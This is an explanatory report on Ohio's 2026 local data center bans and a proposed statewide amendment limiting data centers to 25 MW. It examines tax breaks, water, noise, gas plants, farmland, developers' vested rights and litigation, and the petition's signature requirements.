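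This comparison would be unfair if the industry would not have come without the exemption. Thirty-seven other states offer one, and Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told News 5 Cleveland that ending Ohio's would be "devastating." The Chamber's consultants were more measured, predicting that ending the exemption would reduce data center investment by about 35 percent over five years and leave Ohio with $500 million less in total tax revenue.

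By that estimate, about 65 percent of the investment would come without the exemption. Taxing that share in 2024 would have brought the state and local governments about $470 million. Losing 35 percent of the industry's $1 billion in tax would have cost them about $350 million, so the exemption cost Ohio about $120 million more than it brought in. In 2025, taxing the same 65 percent would have brought in about $1.3 billion. The taxes linked to the industry would have had to nearly quadruple for the exemption to break even that year, so it probably fell much further short than in 2024. This calculation is rough, and it favors the exemption by assuming that, without it, Ohio would also lose about a third of the tax from data centers already operating.

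A better argument for the industry is that Ohio should tax data centers' equipment the way it taxes factories'. The state's largest sales-tax break, worth about $2.5 billion a year, is for manufacturers' production equipment, and data centers use servers to produce their services. But factories usually employ many more people for each dollar of equipment.

Tax breaks for data centers can also cost the state far more than they cost the town. If the companies using Trenton's data center qualify for the full exemption, the state would lose more tax revenue on the first $1 billion of equipment than the city's abatement would cost over 15 years.

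### Water

How much water a data center needs depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. Cooling towers let some of the water evaporate, which uses little electricity but requires a constant supply of new water. A closed-loop system reuses the same water and releases the heat through chillers or fans. It needs little water after the first filling but usually uses more electricity than cooling towers do.

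Google reports the water use of each of its sites. In 2024 its New Albany data center used 405 million gallons, Lancaster used 207 million, and Columbus, which was just starting up, used 177 million, according to Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus data center secrets exposed*. New Albany, one of the state's larger sites, averaged 1.1 million gallons a day, about as much as 3,700 homes use. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, an analysis of satellite images and permits, estimates the site's computing capacity at 339 MW and identifies cooling towers on one of its buildings.

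Across a whole region, these amounts are modest. The Ohio Chamber's research foundation predicted that data centers will account for 8 percent of water use in central Ohio by 2030 and 1 percent in the Cincinnati-Dayton area, according to WYSU's *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (2026). The Chamber wasn't neutral, since it used the study to argue for restoring the tax break. Its earlier study, however, cited a state forecast of 56 occasions by 2040 when central Ohio's water demand would exceed supply, and of $350 million to $455 million in new water infrastructure, Signal Ohio reported. Industry of all kinds, not only data centers, drives that forecast.

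The Ohio Environmental Council (2026) has warned that data centers could withdraw up to 150 billion gallons of water over five years. That would average 30 billion gallons a year, about 38 times what Google's three Ohio sites used in 2024, so the estimate depends on an industry far larger than those sites.

A local water system can have trouble with a data center's peak demand even when the annual total is manageable. Some data centers in New Albany need 3 to 4 million gallons a day, but only when they refresh their systems, which happens several times a year. The city schedules these refreshes with Columbus, which supplies the water, and some companies fill storage tanks at night. New Albany hasn't needed more water capacity from Columbus in the past decade. A village with a few wells would find it harder to meet these peaks.

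Google says it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk. Microsoft has pledged "zero water for cooling," and Amazon has a "water neutral" pledge, according to the Ohio House's *More than electricity data centers water use scrutinized*. Microsoft's pledge would reduce the water a site takes from the local supply, but a company can meet a water-neutral pledge by restoring water elsewhere, which may not help the town's wells.

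Closed-loop cooling saves water in town, but if it uses more electricity, it may increase water use at power plants. The Chamber's foundation expects that generating electricity for data centers will use more water than cooling them, since most power plants need cooling too.

Wastewater is a separate concern because evaporation in a cooling tower concentrates minerals and treatment chemicals in the remaining water. The Chamber says 95 percent of Ohio's data centers connect to local water and sewer systems, so a treatment plant usually handles their wastewater before it reaches a river. New Albany says that it and Columbus have repeatedly checked for the pollutants found in data center wastewater elsewhere and haven't found them.

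The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a general permit that would have made it easier for data centers to discharge directly into rivers and Lake Erie, but dropped the plan in July 2026 after more than 7,000 comments, most of them negative. Each data center that wants to discharge this way now needs its own permit, and local people get a chance to comment, according to the Alliance for the Great Lakes' *Ohio Water Victory Builds Momentum for Data Center Protections* (2026). Helena Volzer, who campaigned against the general permit for the Alliance, expects little to change because most data centers find sewers more convenient, according to WYSU's *Ohio EPA drops plan to permit data center discharges into lakes, rivers* (2026).

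### Noise

Data centers' fans and chillers make noise day and night, and backup generators add to it during tests. In June 2025, visitors from Perry, the village that later voted to require financial guarantees, measured the noise at a New Albany data center between 9 and 11 p.m. Near a side gate with no sound barriers, the level was about 44 decibels, and 54 to 65 when cars passed, according to Perry Village's *Data Center Trip* (2025). Forty-four decibels is about as loud as a quiet office.

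This was one site on one night, and the meter used a scale, dBA, that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so it can understate the hum neighbors often describe. The EESI, a nonprofit that studies energy policy, found that complaints across the country tend to be about how constant the noise is rather than how loud. Its figure of 96 decibels for data centers is the level servers can together produce inside a building, not what people hear at home.

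New Albany says it knows of only four noise complaints about operating data centers in more than 15 years, all resolved within days. That count evidently leaves out a more serious dispute that appears in the city's own records. In September 2025, people living near Google's campus began complaining regularly about exhaust fans. Google hired a sound engineer, tried temporary measures, and scheduled a permanent fix to begin in June 2026.

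A smaller data center can be louder than a large one. In a video described by BroBible, a homeowner near a 30 MW site in Dowagiac, Michigan, measured 58 to 63 decibels from the porch. An increase of ten decibels sounds about twice as loud, so the porch would have sounded at least twice as loud as the New Albany gate. A homeowner's meter is weak evidence, but the noise neighbors hear depends on fan design, sound barriers and distance as well as the data center's size.

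### Backup generators and gas plants

Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures. Google's planned site at Franklin Furnace, in Scioto County, would have 197 of them, according to Salley (2026) in *Ohio EPA to hold public meeting on air permit*. Diesel exhaust is harmful, and the community already has two major industrial polluters on the same road. However, emergency generators normally run only for tests and outages, and Google has asked for legally binding limits on their emissions. Estimating the pollution requires knowing how many hours the generators will run as well as how many there are.

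Gas plants built to power a data center are a bigger concern because they run most of the time. The industry and some officials favor them because they reduce how much power data centers draw from the shared grid. New Albany expects its data centers to generate as much as 1,000 MW this way. Generating that much power from gas continuously would emit roughly 3.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, along with nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Jeffrey Bielicki, a researcher, told WVXU that pollution from power plants serving data centers can cause respiratory illness. Distant plants on the grid can cause it too, so part of the effect of building a plant on site is to change who breathes the pollution.

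In Hilliard, a Columbus suburb, AEP Ohio planned a 72.9 MW fuel cell plant on Amazon's campus, according to the City of Hilliard's *Data Center Fuel Cells FAQs*. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction. This produces much less nitrogen oxide than burning the gas but still releases carbon dioxide. The city appealed the plant's air permit in 2025 and dropped the appeal in September 2026, according to WOSU's *Hilliard drops appeal on permit for natural gas fuel cells* (2026).

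Towns have little say over large gas plants, because the Ohio Power Siting Board licenses them and the Ohio EPA issues their air permits. At a hearing in Millersport, east of Columbus, on November 10, residents asked the Ohio EPA to reject a permit for a data center's gas plant or add conditions to it (Miller, 2026, *Millersport area residents tell the EPA to reject application*). Later that month, the siting board approved two gas plants for data centers, in Fairfield and Pickaway counties (Farm and Dairy, 2026, *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers*). Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* contrasts such approvals with renewable energy projects that the state has blocked because of local objections.

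### Farmland

Data centers occupy far more land than their buildings cover. Piqua's two planned buildings have about 16 acres of floor space on a 607-acre site, and the Franklin Furnace project has about 11 acres on a 792-acre site. Trenton's project is much denser, with 20 acres of floor space on 140 acres. The rest of the land is used for substations, ponds, roads and buffers, or is kept for expansion. Signal Ohio reported that Google's site near Lima is larger than the National Mall in Washington.

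Ohio has more than 13 million acres of farmland, so 50 sites as large as Piqua's would take about 0.2 percent of it. The loss matters more locally because developers want large, flat sites near transmission lines, and neighboring farmers can lose land they rent. Data centers have already replaced thousands of undeveloped acres in New Albany, according to The American Prospect (2026).

Local officials often respond to concerns about lost farmland by saying that industry was coming anyway. Piqua, for example, had marked its site for growth in 2007 and zoned it for heavy industry. Building on old industrial land, such as the former Stuart power plant site in Adams County, avoids most of the farmland loss. Wide buffers add to it, because the empty land that protects neighbors from noise can't be farmed.

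### What a 25 MW limit would prevent

A 25 MW limit would do the most to reduce on-site power generation and land use. Few developers would build a large gas plant for a site that small, and Hilliard's fuel cells alone could supply nearly three sites of that size. A 25 MW data center might need a dozen or so backup generators instead of nearly 200. If it used as much power per acre as the Trenton project, it would fit on about 14 acres, although a power limit wouldn't stop a developer from buying more.

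The limit does less to prevent heavy water use. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a commonly used national average, a 25 MW data center would use about 100 million gallons a year. That is more than half of what Google's Columbus site used in 2024, and possibly more than a much larger site with closed-loop cooling would use. A town worried about its wells would get more protection from a cap on water use or a rule on cooling. It would need separate rules for noise, such as a decibel limit at the property line and a minimum distance from houses.

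The limit doesn't change the tax terms for data centers small enough to be allowed, and it rules out the larger projects that pay the most. Austin Baurichter, who co-wrote the statewide amendment, acknowledged to WOUB that a ban could have economic effects. Baurichter expects data centers to be worse for Ohio in the long run than any other kind of development, but admitted having no "silver bullet" for what should replace them.

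## What happens to data centers already planned or under construction?

Most of the projects the November measures targeted were far larger than 25 MW, but some already had permits or signed agreements. Ohio courts generally let a developer build under the rules in force when it applied for a permit. A developer that has only announced a plan has much less protection. By early December, two companies had backed away from their projects, one had sued, and the others had done neither.

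### Projects that stopped

The mayor of Oregon, Ohio, put the Vantage Data Centers plan on hold in late September until the vote, according to The Blade's *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (2026). Within two days of the election, Vantage said the project "will not move forward as proposed," AIStockWire reported. That wording leaves open a smaller data center in Oregon or a large one outside the city, though the smaller one is unlikely because Vantage mainly builds for hyperscale customers.

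Smartland Energy was less definite about Upper Sandusky. In a Facebook post two days after the vote, it said it respected the outcome and would take time to reflect, according to The VW Independent. The charter amendment bans data centers, but Smartland itself had proposed only a 150 MW gas plant, and planned to sell the electricity to a data center next door. The Ohio Power Siting Board licenses plants that size, and under state law a city can't require its own permit for a plant the board has approved. Smartland could therefore still try to build the plant, but it would need a different customer.

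In Wilmington, the proposed $6 billion data center has lost the zoning it needed on four parcels. The city has no ban, so the council could rezone the land again, and residents could then petition for another referendum. The developer could also look for land that already has industrial zoning. Granville's ban affects only future proposals because nobody had planned a data center there.

### When does a developer gain the right to build?

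Two weeks before the election, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled on how far along a project must be before a local government can no longer change the rules for it. The developer Bristolville 25 had bought land in a Lordstown industrial zone in February 2025 to build four three-story data centers, which the zoning allowed. It gave the village a draft site plan that October. The next day, the zoning administrator warned that a ban was pending, and the council passed it two weeks later. The moratorium that replaced the ban runs through the end of 2026.

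Bristolville argued that the village had to apply the law in force on the day it received the plan. Bristolville relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), in which the court held that an owner secures the right to a building permit, known as a vested right, "upon the filing of the application for the permit."

The justices unanimously ruled against Bristolville, which had barely started Lordstown's approval process, because it hadn't yet applied for a permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). In Lordstown, a developer first shares its plans with village officials, then works out details such as utilities and stormwater with them. The planning commission must approve the final site plan before the developer can apply for a zoning permit.

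The company also cited a 1941 case in which the court ordered a city to issue a permit even though an emergency ordinance had banned the building. But the owner in that case had previously held a permit, which had expired, and the city hadn't followed its own procedure for changing the zoning.

The Lordstown ruling favors local governments with long review processes because they have more time to change their rules after a developer appears. Developers can reasonably complain that a village controls how long its own review takes. Other states may protect projects from rule changes at an earlier stage. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center on November 12 under the city's old zoning because the developers had submitted their plans before the rules changed (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

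The ruling probably also weakens K-Nova II's suit against Commercial Point, which similarly concerns a village's refusal to process a site plan. But the ruling doesn't permanently keep data centers out of Lordstown, as village officials stressed in the Tribune Chronicle's *Lordstown officials discuss Supreme Court ruling on data center* (2026). Bristolville can try again when the moratorium ends, unless Lordstown extends it or adopts new restrictions first.

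### Amazon in Sunbury

Amazon's position in Sunbury looks weak under the Lordstown ruling. In February 2026, the city told residents that Amazon had an "entitlement right" to develop a data center on its land. The city's *Data Center Development in Sunbury, Ohio* (2026) explains that the council rezoned the land in May 2024 to an industrial district that permits data centers. But Lordstown's zoning also permitted data centers when Bristolville bought its land. An owner without a permit or an equivalent right can rely on zoning only while it remains in force.

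Amazon hadn't submitted a site plan for its Sunbury data center by February. It also needed a development agreement with the city on who would pay for a new sewage pumping station, a water tank, pipes and at least one road. GDELT Cloud's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium pausing Amazon data center project* (2026), an entry in an automated database of news events, says the council adopted a moratorium in April that lasts until January 2027. Amazon may therefore have had little chance to make progress after February.

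Trey Dockendorf, a Sunbury resident, argued after the vote that the ban should stop Amazon's project because the city had never approved the development agreement. City manager Daryl Hennessy said the city's lawyers were still determining what the ban meant for the project, according to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026).

In a tax deal with Amazon, Sunbury agreed to exempt 87.5 percent of the new property value from tax for 15 years and 75 percent for another 15. In return, Amazon promised to invest at least $2 billion and create at least 50 jobs. The exemption determines what Amazon would pay if it built, but does not guarantee that Amazon may build. The company has other options. It considered sites in Indiana, Virginia and Minnesota before it chose Sunbury.

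### Meta's contracts in Piqua and Aligned's appeal in Pataskala

Whether Piqua's ban applies to Meta's project may depend on what Meta obtained before the vote. If it had the permits it needs by then, it can claim a vested right to build. If it had only its development and utility agreements with the city, it would have to rely more on contract law.

The US Constitution prohibits states, and therefore cities, from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts." The Ohio Constitution places a similar limit on the state legislature. Under the federal rule, courts first ask whether a new law seriously undermines a contract. If it does, they ask whether the law is a reasonable way to serve a legitimate public purpose. They are more skeptical when a government is trying to get out of its own contract, as Piqua would be.

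Piqua could answer that a government can't sign away its power to protect the public. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court let Mississippi ban lotteries even though the state had given a company a 25-year charter to run one. That ban was part of a new state constitution that voters had ratified, so the case is a fairly close parallel to a city charter amendment. But the court has since enforced governments' contracts more strictly, so Meta would have a serious argument. Even if Piqua's ban held up, the city might owe Meta damages, depending on the terms they signed. The commissioners who replace the three that voters recalled will have to decide how hard to defend the ban.

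In Pataskala, the city council had already turned Aligned Data Centers down. Aligned asked a judge in September to review the decision, and the effect of the ban on that case is uncertain. If Aligned had filed a complete application that the council should have approved, *Gibson* suggests that the later ban wouldn't defeat the application. If the council was right to refuse, Aligned would have to apply again, and the ban would then apply. Aligned's chances also depend on whether it asked for a rezoning or for a permit for something the zoning already allows, because courts give councils much more freedom to refuse a rezoning.

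### The data center under construction in Trenton

Prologis has the best claim of any developer affected by the new bans. Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the industrial district, and that September it began approving plans for the company's 250 MW project. On December 16 it issued a zoning certificate, which confirmed that the land could be used for a data center. A resident appealed the site plan approval in April 2026. The city kept issuing permits during the appeal, which failed in June.

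News outlets disagreed about what the ban would do to the project. Rogelberg, citing the local *Journal-News*, wrote that it probably wouldn't affect construction. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, wrote that it put the project's future in question. Nissley's description proved more accurate, at least in the short term. On November 9, attorneys for residents demanded in a letter that the city revoke Prologis's zoning certificate. Three days later, Prologis sued Trenton in federal court.

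Prologis argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and can't apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project." It says it relied on valid permits and has spent more than $42 million. The city said it would defend against the lawsuit and was still reviewing the residents' demand, Giella reported. Lorie Blankenship, a leader of the local campaign, responded that photographs of the site in the company's complaint showed why residents should have had a say.

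This case is awkward for the city because it has to defend an amendment that its council tried to keep off the ballot, against a company whose project the council supports. In August, the Ohio Supreme Court let that company, Prologis, join Trenton's side in the earlier petition case because Prologis said it needed to protect its investment, according to The Times Leader's *Court allows construction company to argue for data center* (2026).

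The residents can cite *Smith v. Juillerat* (1954), in which the Ohio Supreme Court held that spending money on preliminary work for a planned use doesn't create a vested right to it. They can also question how much Prologis has built. The $42 million covers construction and other development costs, and is only about 18 percent of the $233 million that Trenton's finance director estimated the four finished buildings would be worth. A judge might also ask how much of the $42 million Prologis spent after July 8, when residents filed their petition and the company could see that a ban was possible.

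Still, Prologis has a zoning certificate and is already building, so its position is much closer to that of the owner in *Gibson* than to Bristolville's. Barry Blankenship, another leader of the campaign, had also acknowledged in a WVXU story carried by WYSU that the amendment wouldn't stop this data center. His view doesn't bind a court, but it suggests even the amendment's supporters expected it to apply only to later projects. Prologis will probably be able to finish, though the lawsuit could take a long time. Because the case depends heavily on Ohio property law, the federal judge could ask the Ohio Supreme Court to settle any question its earlier rulings leave open.

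### Amazon's site outside Trenton

Trenton's ban applies only within the city limits, and Amazon's proposed 18-building campus is outside them. According to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026), the Prologis site is in the city's industrial park, while the Amazon site, about 600 acres, borders the city. Rogelberg's article can give the opposite impression because it describes the Prologis project as "nearby" and the Amazon campus as something organizers hoped to keep out of the city.

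Trenton had tried to annex that land through a procedure that Ohio law reserves for significant economic development projects, according to *As Trenton pursues 600-acre annexation, neighboring residents worry* (Knobel and DeLancey, 2026). The land includes 243 acres in Madison Township and 358 in St. Clair Township. Amazon offered each township $5 million, but the trustees of both rejected the annexation in late August.

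Jeff Willoughby, who heads the Madison Township trustees, said the new boundary would create a hard-to-serve island of township land and split roads between jurisdictions. He also said the township wanted protections for nearby residents worried about noise, stormwater and the view from their front doors. Trenton had treated the negotiations as "a total financial transaction," he told reporters, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026).

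Despite their objections, the trustees had not ruled out a data center there. *Townships move to capture future data center tax revenue* (Dippold, 2026) reported that both townships had taken steps earlier that month to create a tax increment financing district on the land. Such a district sets aside the extra property tax from new development to pay for local improvements. Willoughby said that Madison Township was still open to an agreement and that Amazon could come to it directly.

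The townships' rejection was supposed to lead to a public hearing before the Butler County commissioners, who had the final say. But Trenton withdrew its petition in mid-September and the county canceled the hearing, according to *Public hearing canceled after Trenton withdraws annexation petition* (Knobel, 2026). Trenton could still annex the land, although Nissley wrote that the November vote blocks the annexation. The ban would then apply there, however, so Amazon would have no reason to want the annexation.

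Amazon could instead try to build under township rules. Halloran (2026) noted in *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?* that Madison Township doesn't control its own zoning. Butler County apparently controls it, and in June the county adopted a moratorium for the townships it zones, so Amazon would probably have to wait for the moratorium to end before building on the Madison side. Knobel (2026) reported in *Three developments to watch this week in Trenton's Amazon data center fight* that St. Clair Township was considering its own data center rules in October, the same week Amazon planned to hold a public open house.

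If Amazon builds there, Trenton residents could live beside a campus much larger than the one in their industrial park, while the townships collect the property tax and set or negotiate the conditions. Other cities with bans face the same risk wherever suitable land lies just outside their limits. A ban in one city can also increase a neighboring community's bargaining power, since the developer has fewer places to build.

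The 25 MW bans also don't cover smaller sites. A developer might try to split a campus into several data centers, each under the limit, and a court would have to decide whether they counted as one. In Trenton, splitting the Prologis project by building wouldn't be enough. Its four buildings average more than 60 MW each, so Prologis would need at least ten separate data centers to reach the same total.

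### EdgeConneX in Ashville

Ashville's referendum canceled the village's deal with EdgeConneX but did not ban the project, which is moving ahead. In November, after the vote, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved an 800 MW gas plant for the campus. The board acknowledged the result but said it could issue the permit regardless, according to Focal News' *Ohio Regulators Approve 800-Megawatt Gas Plant for Ashville Data Center* (2026). It found that the plant would serve the public interest, citing economic benefits and the company's promises to limit noise and construction hours.

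The board also cited support from the village council and the school district. Citing the council was strange so soon after voters had overruled it, although the referendum was about the agreement and not the power plant. State Representative Tristan Rader, a nonvoting member of the board, objected that the plant would be close enough to homes to cast a shadow on them. A playground, a park and a soccer field are also nearby.

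The permit covers the power plant but not the two data centers, which must still meet the village's ordinary rules. The plant won't connect to the grid under the current plan, so it would have no customers if the data centers didn't open. Ashville's 180-day moratorium would have expired by early October unless the village extended it. The village may have more control over the land, which WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* describes as village-owned. If that is correct and the village hasn't already transferred the land, EdgeConneX would need to buy or lease it.

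The vote also put in doubt the payments of up to $102 million that EdgeConneX had agreed to make for village, school and community needs. Ashville announced in October that it had received the first $3.5 million, which it called a donation, according to J News Network's *Ashville says it has received a $3.5 million first payment from EdgeConnex* (2026). Without an agreement, the village could end up with the data centers but not the rest of the payments. EdgeConneX, in turn, has lost the village's commitment to use its best efforts to approve the company's permits. Both sides therefore have reason to negotiate again, and residents could petition for a referendum on a new deal too.

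### Would a city owe compensation?

Both the US and Ohio constitutions require governments to pay for private property they take. A ban leaves the owner with the land, so the owner has to show that the restriction is severe enough to count as a taking. If the ban leaves the land with no economic use, the government almost always has to pay. Otherwise, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of restriction it is. The US Supreme Court set out those factors in *Penn Central* (1978).

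An Ohio landowner who claims a taking can ask a court to order the city to begin appropriation proceedings, in which a jury decides how much the city must pay. In *State ex rel. Shemo v. Mayfield Heights* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court issued such an order for owners whose land the city had limited to single-family houses.

Losing a large share of the land's value usually isn't enough to win compensation. In the leading American zoning case, a company said that new restrictions in Euclid, a village near Cleveland, cut the value of its land from $10,000 an acre to $2,500. The US Supreme Court upheld the zoning in 1926. The company was challenging the law itself, not asking for payment, but courts still cite the case to show how much value zoning can remove.

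Most of the developers in Ohio would struggle to win compensation for the November bans. Industrial land in Oregon or Sunbury can still hold a factory or warehouse, even if a data center company would have paid more for it. Prologis has a better claim because it spent money on a project Trenton had approved. A $42 million judgment could be a serious problem for the city. Trenton expected to collect about $513,000 a year from the data center during the tax abatement, so the judgment would equal more than 80 years of that revenue.

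### Can state law override a city's charter?

Putting a data center ban in a city charter protects it from the city council, but not necessarily from the state legislature. The Ohio constitution bars local regulations that conflict with the state's "general laws," including regulations in a charter. A charter ban is therefore no safer from state law than an ordinary zoning rule.

The main dispute would be over what counts as a general law. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court said that such a law must:

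1. belong to a comprehensive set of state rules on the subject;
2. apply uniformly across Ohio;
3. regulate something itself, instead of only limiting what cities may regulate;
4. set a rule of conduct for citizens generally.

The state law in that case required cities to allow certain manufactured homes in areas zoned for single-family houses. It failed the test, so the cities could keep their own rules.

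The state won a later case about oil and gas. Munroe Falls, a city near Akron, tried to make a company follow local zoning and permit rules before drilling a well that the state had approved. In *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy* (2015), the court ruled four to three against the city because Ohio had a comprehensive system for licensing wells and had put a state agency in charge of it.

By these standards, a one-line law forbidding cities to ban data centers would be vulnerable. A statewide licensing system, with its own rules on noise, water and distance from homes, would have a much better chance of overriding the November bans. The legislature hasn't passed either kind of law, though House Bill 392 would restrict local zoning of data centers. The zoning that voters adopted in Monroe and Sprigg townships has less protection than a city's ban, because the legislature can change the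 statutes that let townships zone.

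## What would the statewide ban do, and can it reach the 2027 ballot?

A constitutional amendment would protect a data center ban much more strongly than the November measures do, because the legislature may be able to override a city's charter but can't override the Ohio Constitution. The amendment would also cover townships, whose residents can't write bans of their own. Conserve Ohio had about 130,000 signatures for its amendment in November 2026. To get on the 2027 ballot, it will probably need at least 443,000 valid signatures by June 30, so it would have to collect them about four times as fast as it has so far.

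### What the amendment would prohibit

The proposal would add Section 36a to Article II of the state constitution, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Title and Summary Certified* (2026). It would come right after a section on conserving natural resources. The ban would cover new construction and changes to existing buildings to house a data center, so a company couldn't avoid it by converting an empty warehouse.

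The proposed amendment defines a data center as a facility that is "used primarily or exclusively for digital information services" and has "an aggregate monthly demand or peak load" above 25 MW, according to the Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*.

The first part would let a steel mill or hospital that uses far more than 25 MW run its own server room, since most of the site does something else. The same phrase appears in a pending property tax bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 999*, where it covers storing, processing and sending data as well as mining virtual currency. If courts read the amendment the same way, it would also ban large bitcoin mines.

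The second part applies the limit to a site's highest power use, so a data center that averages 20 MW but reaches 26 MW on a hot afternoon, when its cooling works hardest, would be too large. The words "peak load" also matter for campuses like the one planned in Ashville, which would run on its own gas plant. Its developer could argue that a site drawing nothing from the grid has no "demand" as utilities use the word, but the site would still have a peak load.

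"Aggregate" suggests adding up the power used by all the buildings on a site. House Bill 999 similarly treats buildings on adjoining parcels as one data center. Combining buildings this way would make it harder for a developer to avoid the limit by splitting up a campus.

The word "monthly" has caused confusion, even on the campaign's website, which described the limit as "25 megawatts of energy per month," according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio residents continue signature collection for petition ban on data centers* (2026). If the limit were 25 megawatt-hours a month, the amendment would ban any data center that used more electricity than about 29 homes. Courts are unlikely to read the amendment that way, because "monthly demand" already has a standard meaning in utility billing.

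K99.1FM's *Ohio Attorney General certifies ‘Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center’ proposal* describes a much stricter amendment, which would also limit data centers to buildings under 5,000 square feet, about the size of two houses. This is probably a mistake, because the definition in the *Journal-News* has no such limit and K99.1FM also gave the wrong number of signatures and the wrong deadline.

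### Existing data centers and projects under way

Data centers already in operation could stay open, since the amendment bans construction, but expanding them would be harder. Keller reported in *Some Ohioans want a constitutional amendment limiting data center development* that Cologix, which runs data centers in the Columbus area, is among the companies enlarging existing sites for AI. If a new building raised a site's total from 20 MW to 40 MW, that building would probably violate the ban. Meta probably could not add buildings to its Prometheus campus.

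If a company keeps the same building but fills it with newer chips that use more power, a court would have to decide whether replacing servers counts as modifying the building. Officials would also have to apply the limit before a new data center had used any electricity, presumably by looking at its electrical design or utility contract.

If voters approved the amendment on November 2, 2027, it would take effect 30 days later, on December 2. Some data centers would be half built by then. Courts usually assume that a new law applies only to the future unless it clearly says otherwise, which would help the developers of those data centers. But the developers couldn't fully rely on *Gibson*, the 1960 case that gives a developer the right to build once it applies for a permit, because that rule comes from Ohio courts and an amendment to the Ohio Constitution could override it. The US Constitution's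 protections for property and contracts would still apply.

The delay also gives developers a reason to start early. A company that expects the ban to pass could try to get its permits and pour its foundations before December 2027. But Andrew Gula, one of the petitioners, told Matter News that submitting enough signatures by the end of 2026 would put "a real chilling effect" on construction. Both could happen if companies hurry to finish projects that already have land and power but hold off on new ones.

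### Why 25 megawatts?

Danielle Kinhalt, an Adams County organizer, described the target as "the mega AI data centers" in the Statehouse News Bureau's *A group is proposing a constitutional amendment*, but the limit would also cover sites well below the largest size. New large data centers commonly need 50 to 100 MW, and hyperscale ones often more than 200 to 500 MW, according to Signal Akron's *Longshot Ohio data center ban amendment clears first hurdle*.

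Barry Blankenship, who led the Trenton petition and also worked on the statewide one, explained the 25 MW figure to K99.1FM by saying it is "the only size data center we really need" for phones, laptops and Facebook.

But Facebook today runs mostly on Meta's own hyperscale data centers, including the one in New Albany. Ohioans could keep using it after a ban, because data centers in other states can serve them and the existing Ohio ones would stay open. Blankenship's argument is stronger as a claim about what Ohio needs to host than about what the internet needs. AEP Ohio's data center tariff also starts at 25 MW, so the ban's limit matches a line state regulators had already drawn between ordinary and very large data centers.

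### The first drive, April to June 2026

Before circulating a petition for a constitutional amendment in Ohio, organizers need at least 1,000 valid signatures and the attorney general's approval of their summary. Jessica Baker, one of the five petitioners, told the Marietta Times that they collected nearly 2,000 signatures in two days. Attorney General Dave Yost certified the title and summary on March 26, the last day allowed.

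Yost's approval meant only that the title and summary were "fair and truthful." His letter, the Ohio Attorney General's *Petition for Initiated Constitutional Amendment* (2026), states that it doesn't endorse the amendment's constitutionality or enforceability. If voters pass the amendment, judges will have to decide whether it is constitutional and enforceable.

The Ohio Ballot Board then had to decide whether the proposal was a single amendment, and on April 2 it voted unanimously that it was. According to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026), splitting the proposal would have required at least twice as many signatures because each part would have needed its own petition.

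The vote left 90 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or almost 4,600 a day. State Senator Bill DeMora, a Democrat on the Ballot Board, told Signal Akron that even the Ohio Democratic Party couldn't collect that many by July without spending a few million dollars on professional signature gatherers. Conserve Ohio had only volunteers. Austin Baurichter said the group was looking for institutional support, "but we also believe in ourselves."

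The signature count rose slowly at first. The campaign reported 25,000 signatures after five weeks, although Baurichter cautioned that volunteers hadn't counted them all, according to WYSU's *Group pushing for ban on big data centers in Ohio* (2026). A week later the total was roughly 27,000, or 6 percent of the requirement, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Ban Faces Long Odds for Ballot* (2026). It then rose quickly to 76,626, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026), and reached 83,742 by late June.

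By then Conserve Ohio had given up on the 2026 ballot, saying that July 1 had been "our best case scenario for the quickest possible action." Henry reported in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the group promised to keep collecting signatures because construction would continue too.

DeMora had compared the campaign to another volunteer drive, for an amendment to abolish property taxes, an issue he thought had angered people more. *Amendment to abolish Ohio property taxes won't be on fall ballot* (Kasler, 2026) reports that the property tax drive started about six months earlier and also missed the 2026 ballot. The two failures suggest that the main obstacle is collecting so many signatures without paid staff, not a lack of public interest in data centers.

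### How many signatures it needs now

The campaign needs signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the most recent election for governor. It also needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the county's vote in at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties. The statewide requirement was 413,487 based on the 2022 election, but record turnout in November 2026 raised it. Kasler described the increase as a challenge for the campaign. More than 1.7 million Ohioans voted before election day, a record for a governor's race, according to Cleveland Magazine's *Ohio Elections Results*.

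The number of signatures required depends on the official count of votes for governor. The previous record was about 4.43 million votes, in 2018. If more people voted for governor in 2026, the campaign needs at least 443,000 valid signatures, about 30,000 more than the previous requirement. At 5 million votes, it would need 500,000.

The campaign also has to collect extra signatures, because elections boards reject duplicates and other invalid ones. An organizer expected to lose 10 to 20 percent, according to 660 AM The Answer. The loss was higher in Trenton, which provides the best recent evidence from the campaign's own network. The elections board there accepted only 72 percent of the signatures, according to *Verified Complaint for Writ of Mandamus in an Expedited Election Matter* (Owens and Baurichter, 2026). A statewide petition may lose fewer, since a city petition also loses people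 who live just outside the city limits. But experienced campaigns leave a large margin too. Recent statewide drives turned in more than 700,000 signatures, WYSU reported, and the leader of the property tax campaign wanted 620,000.

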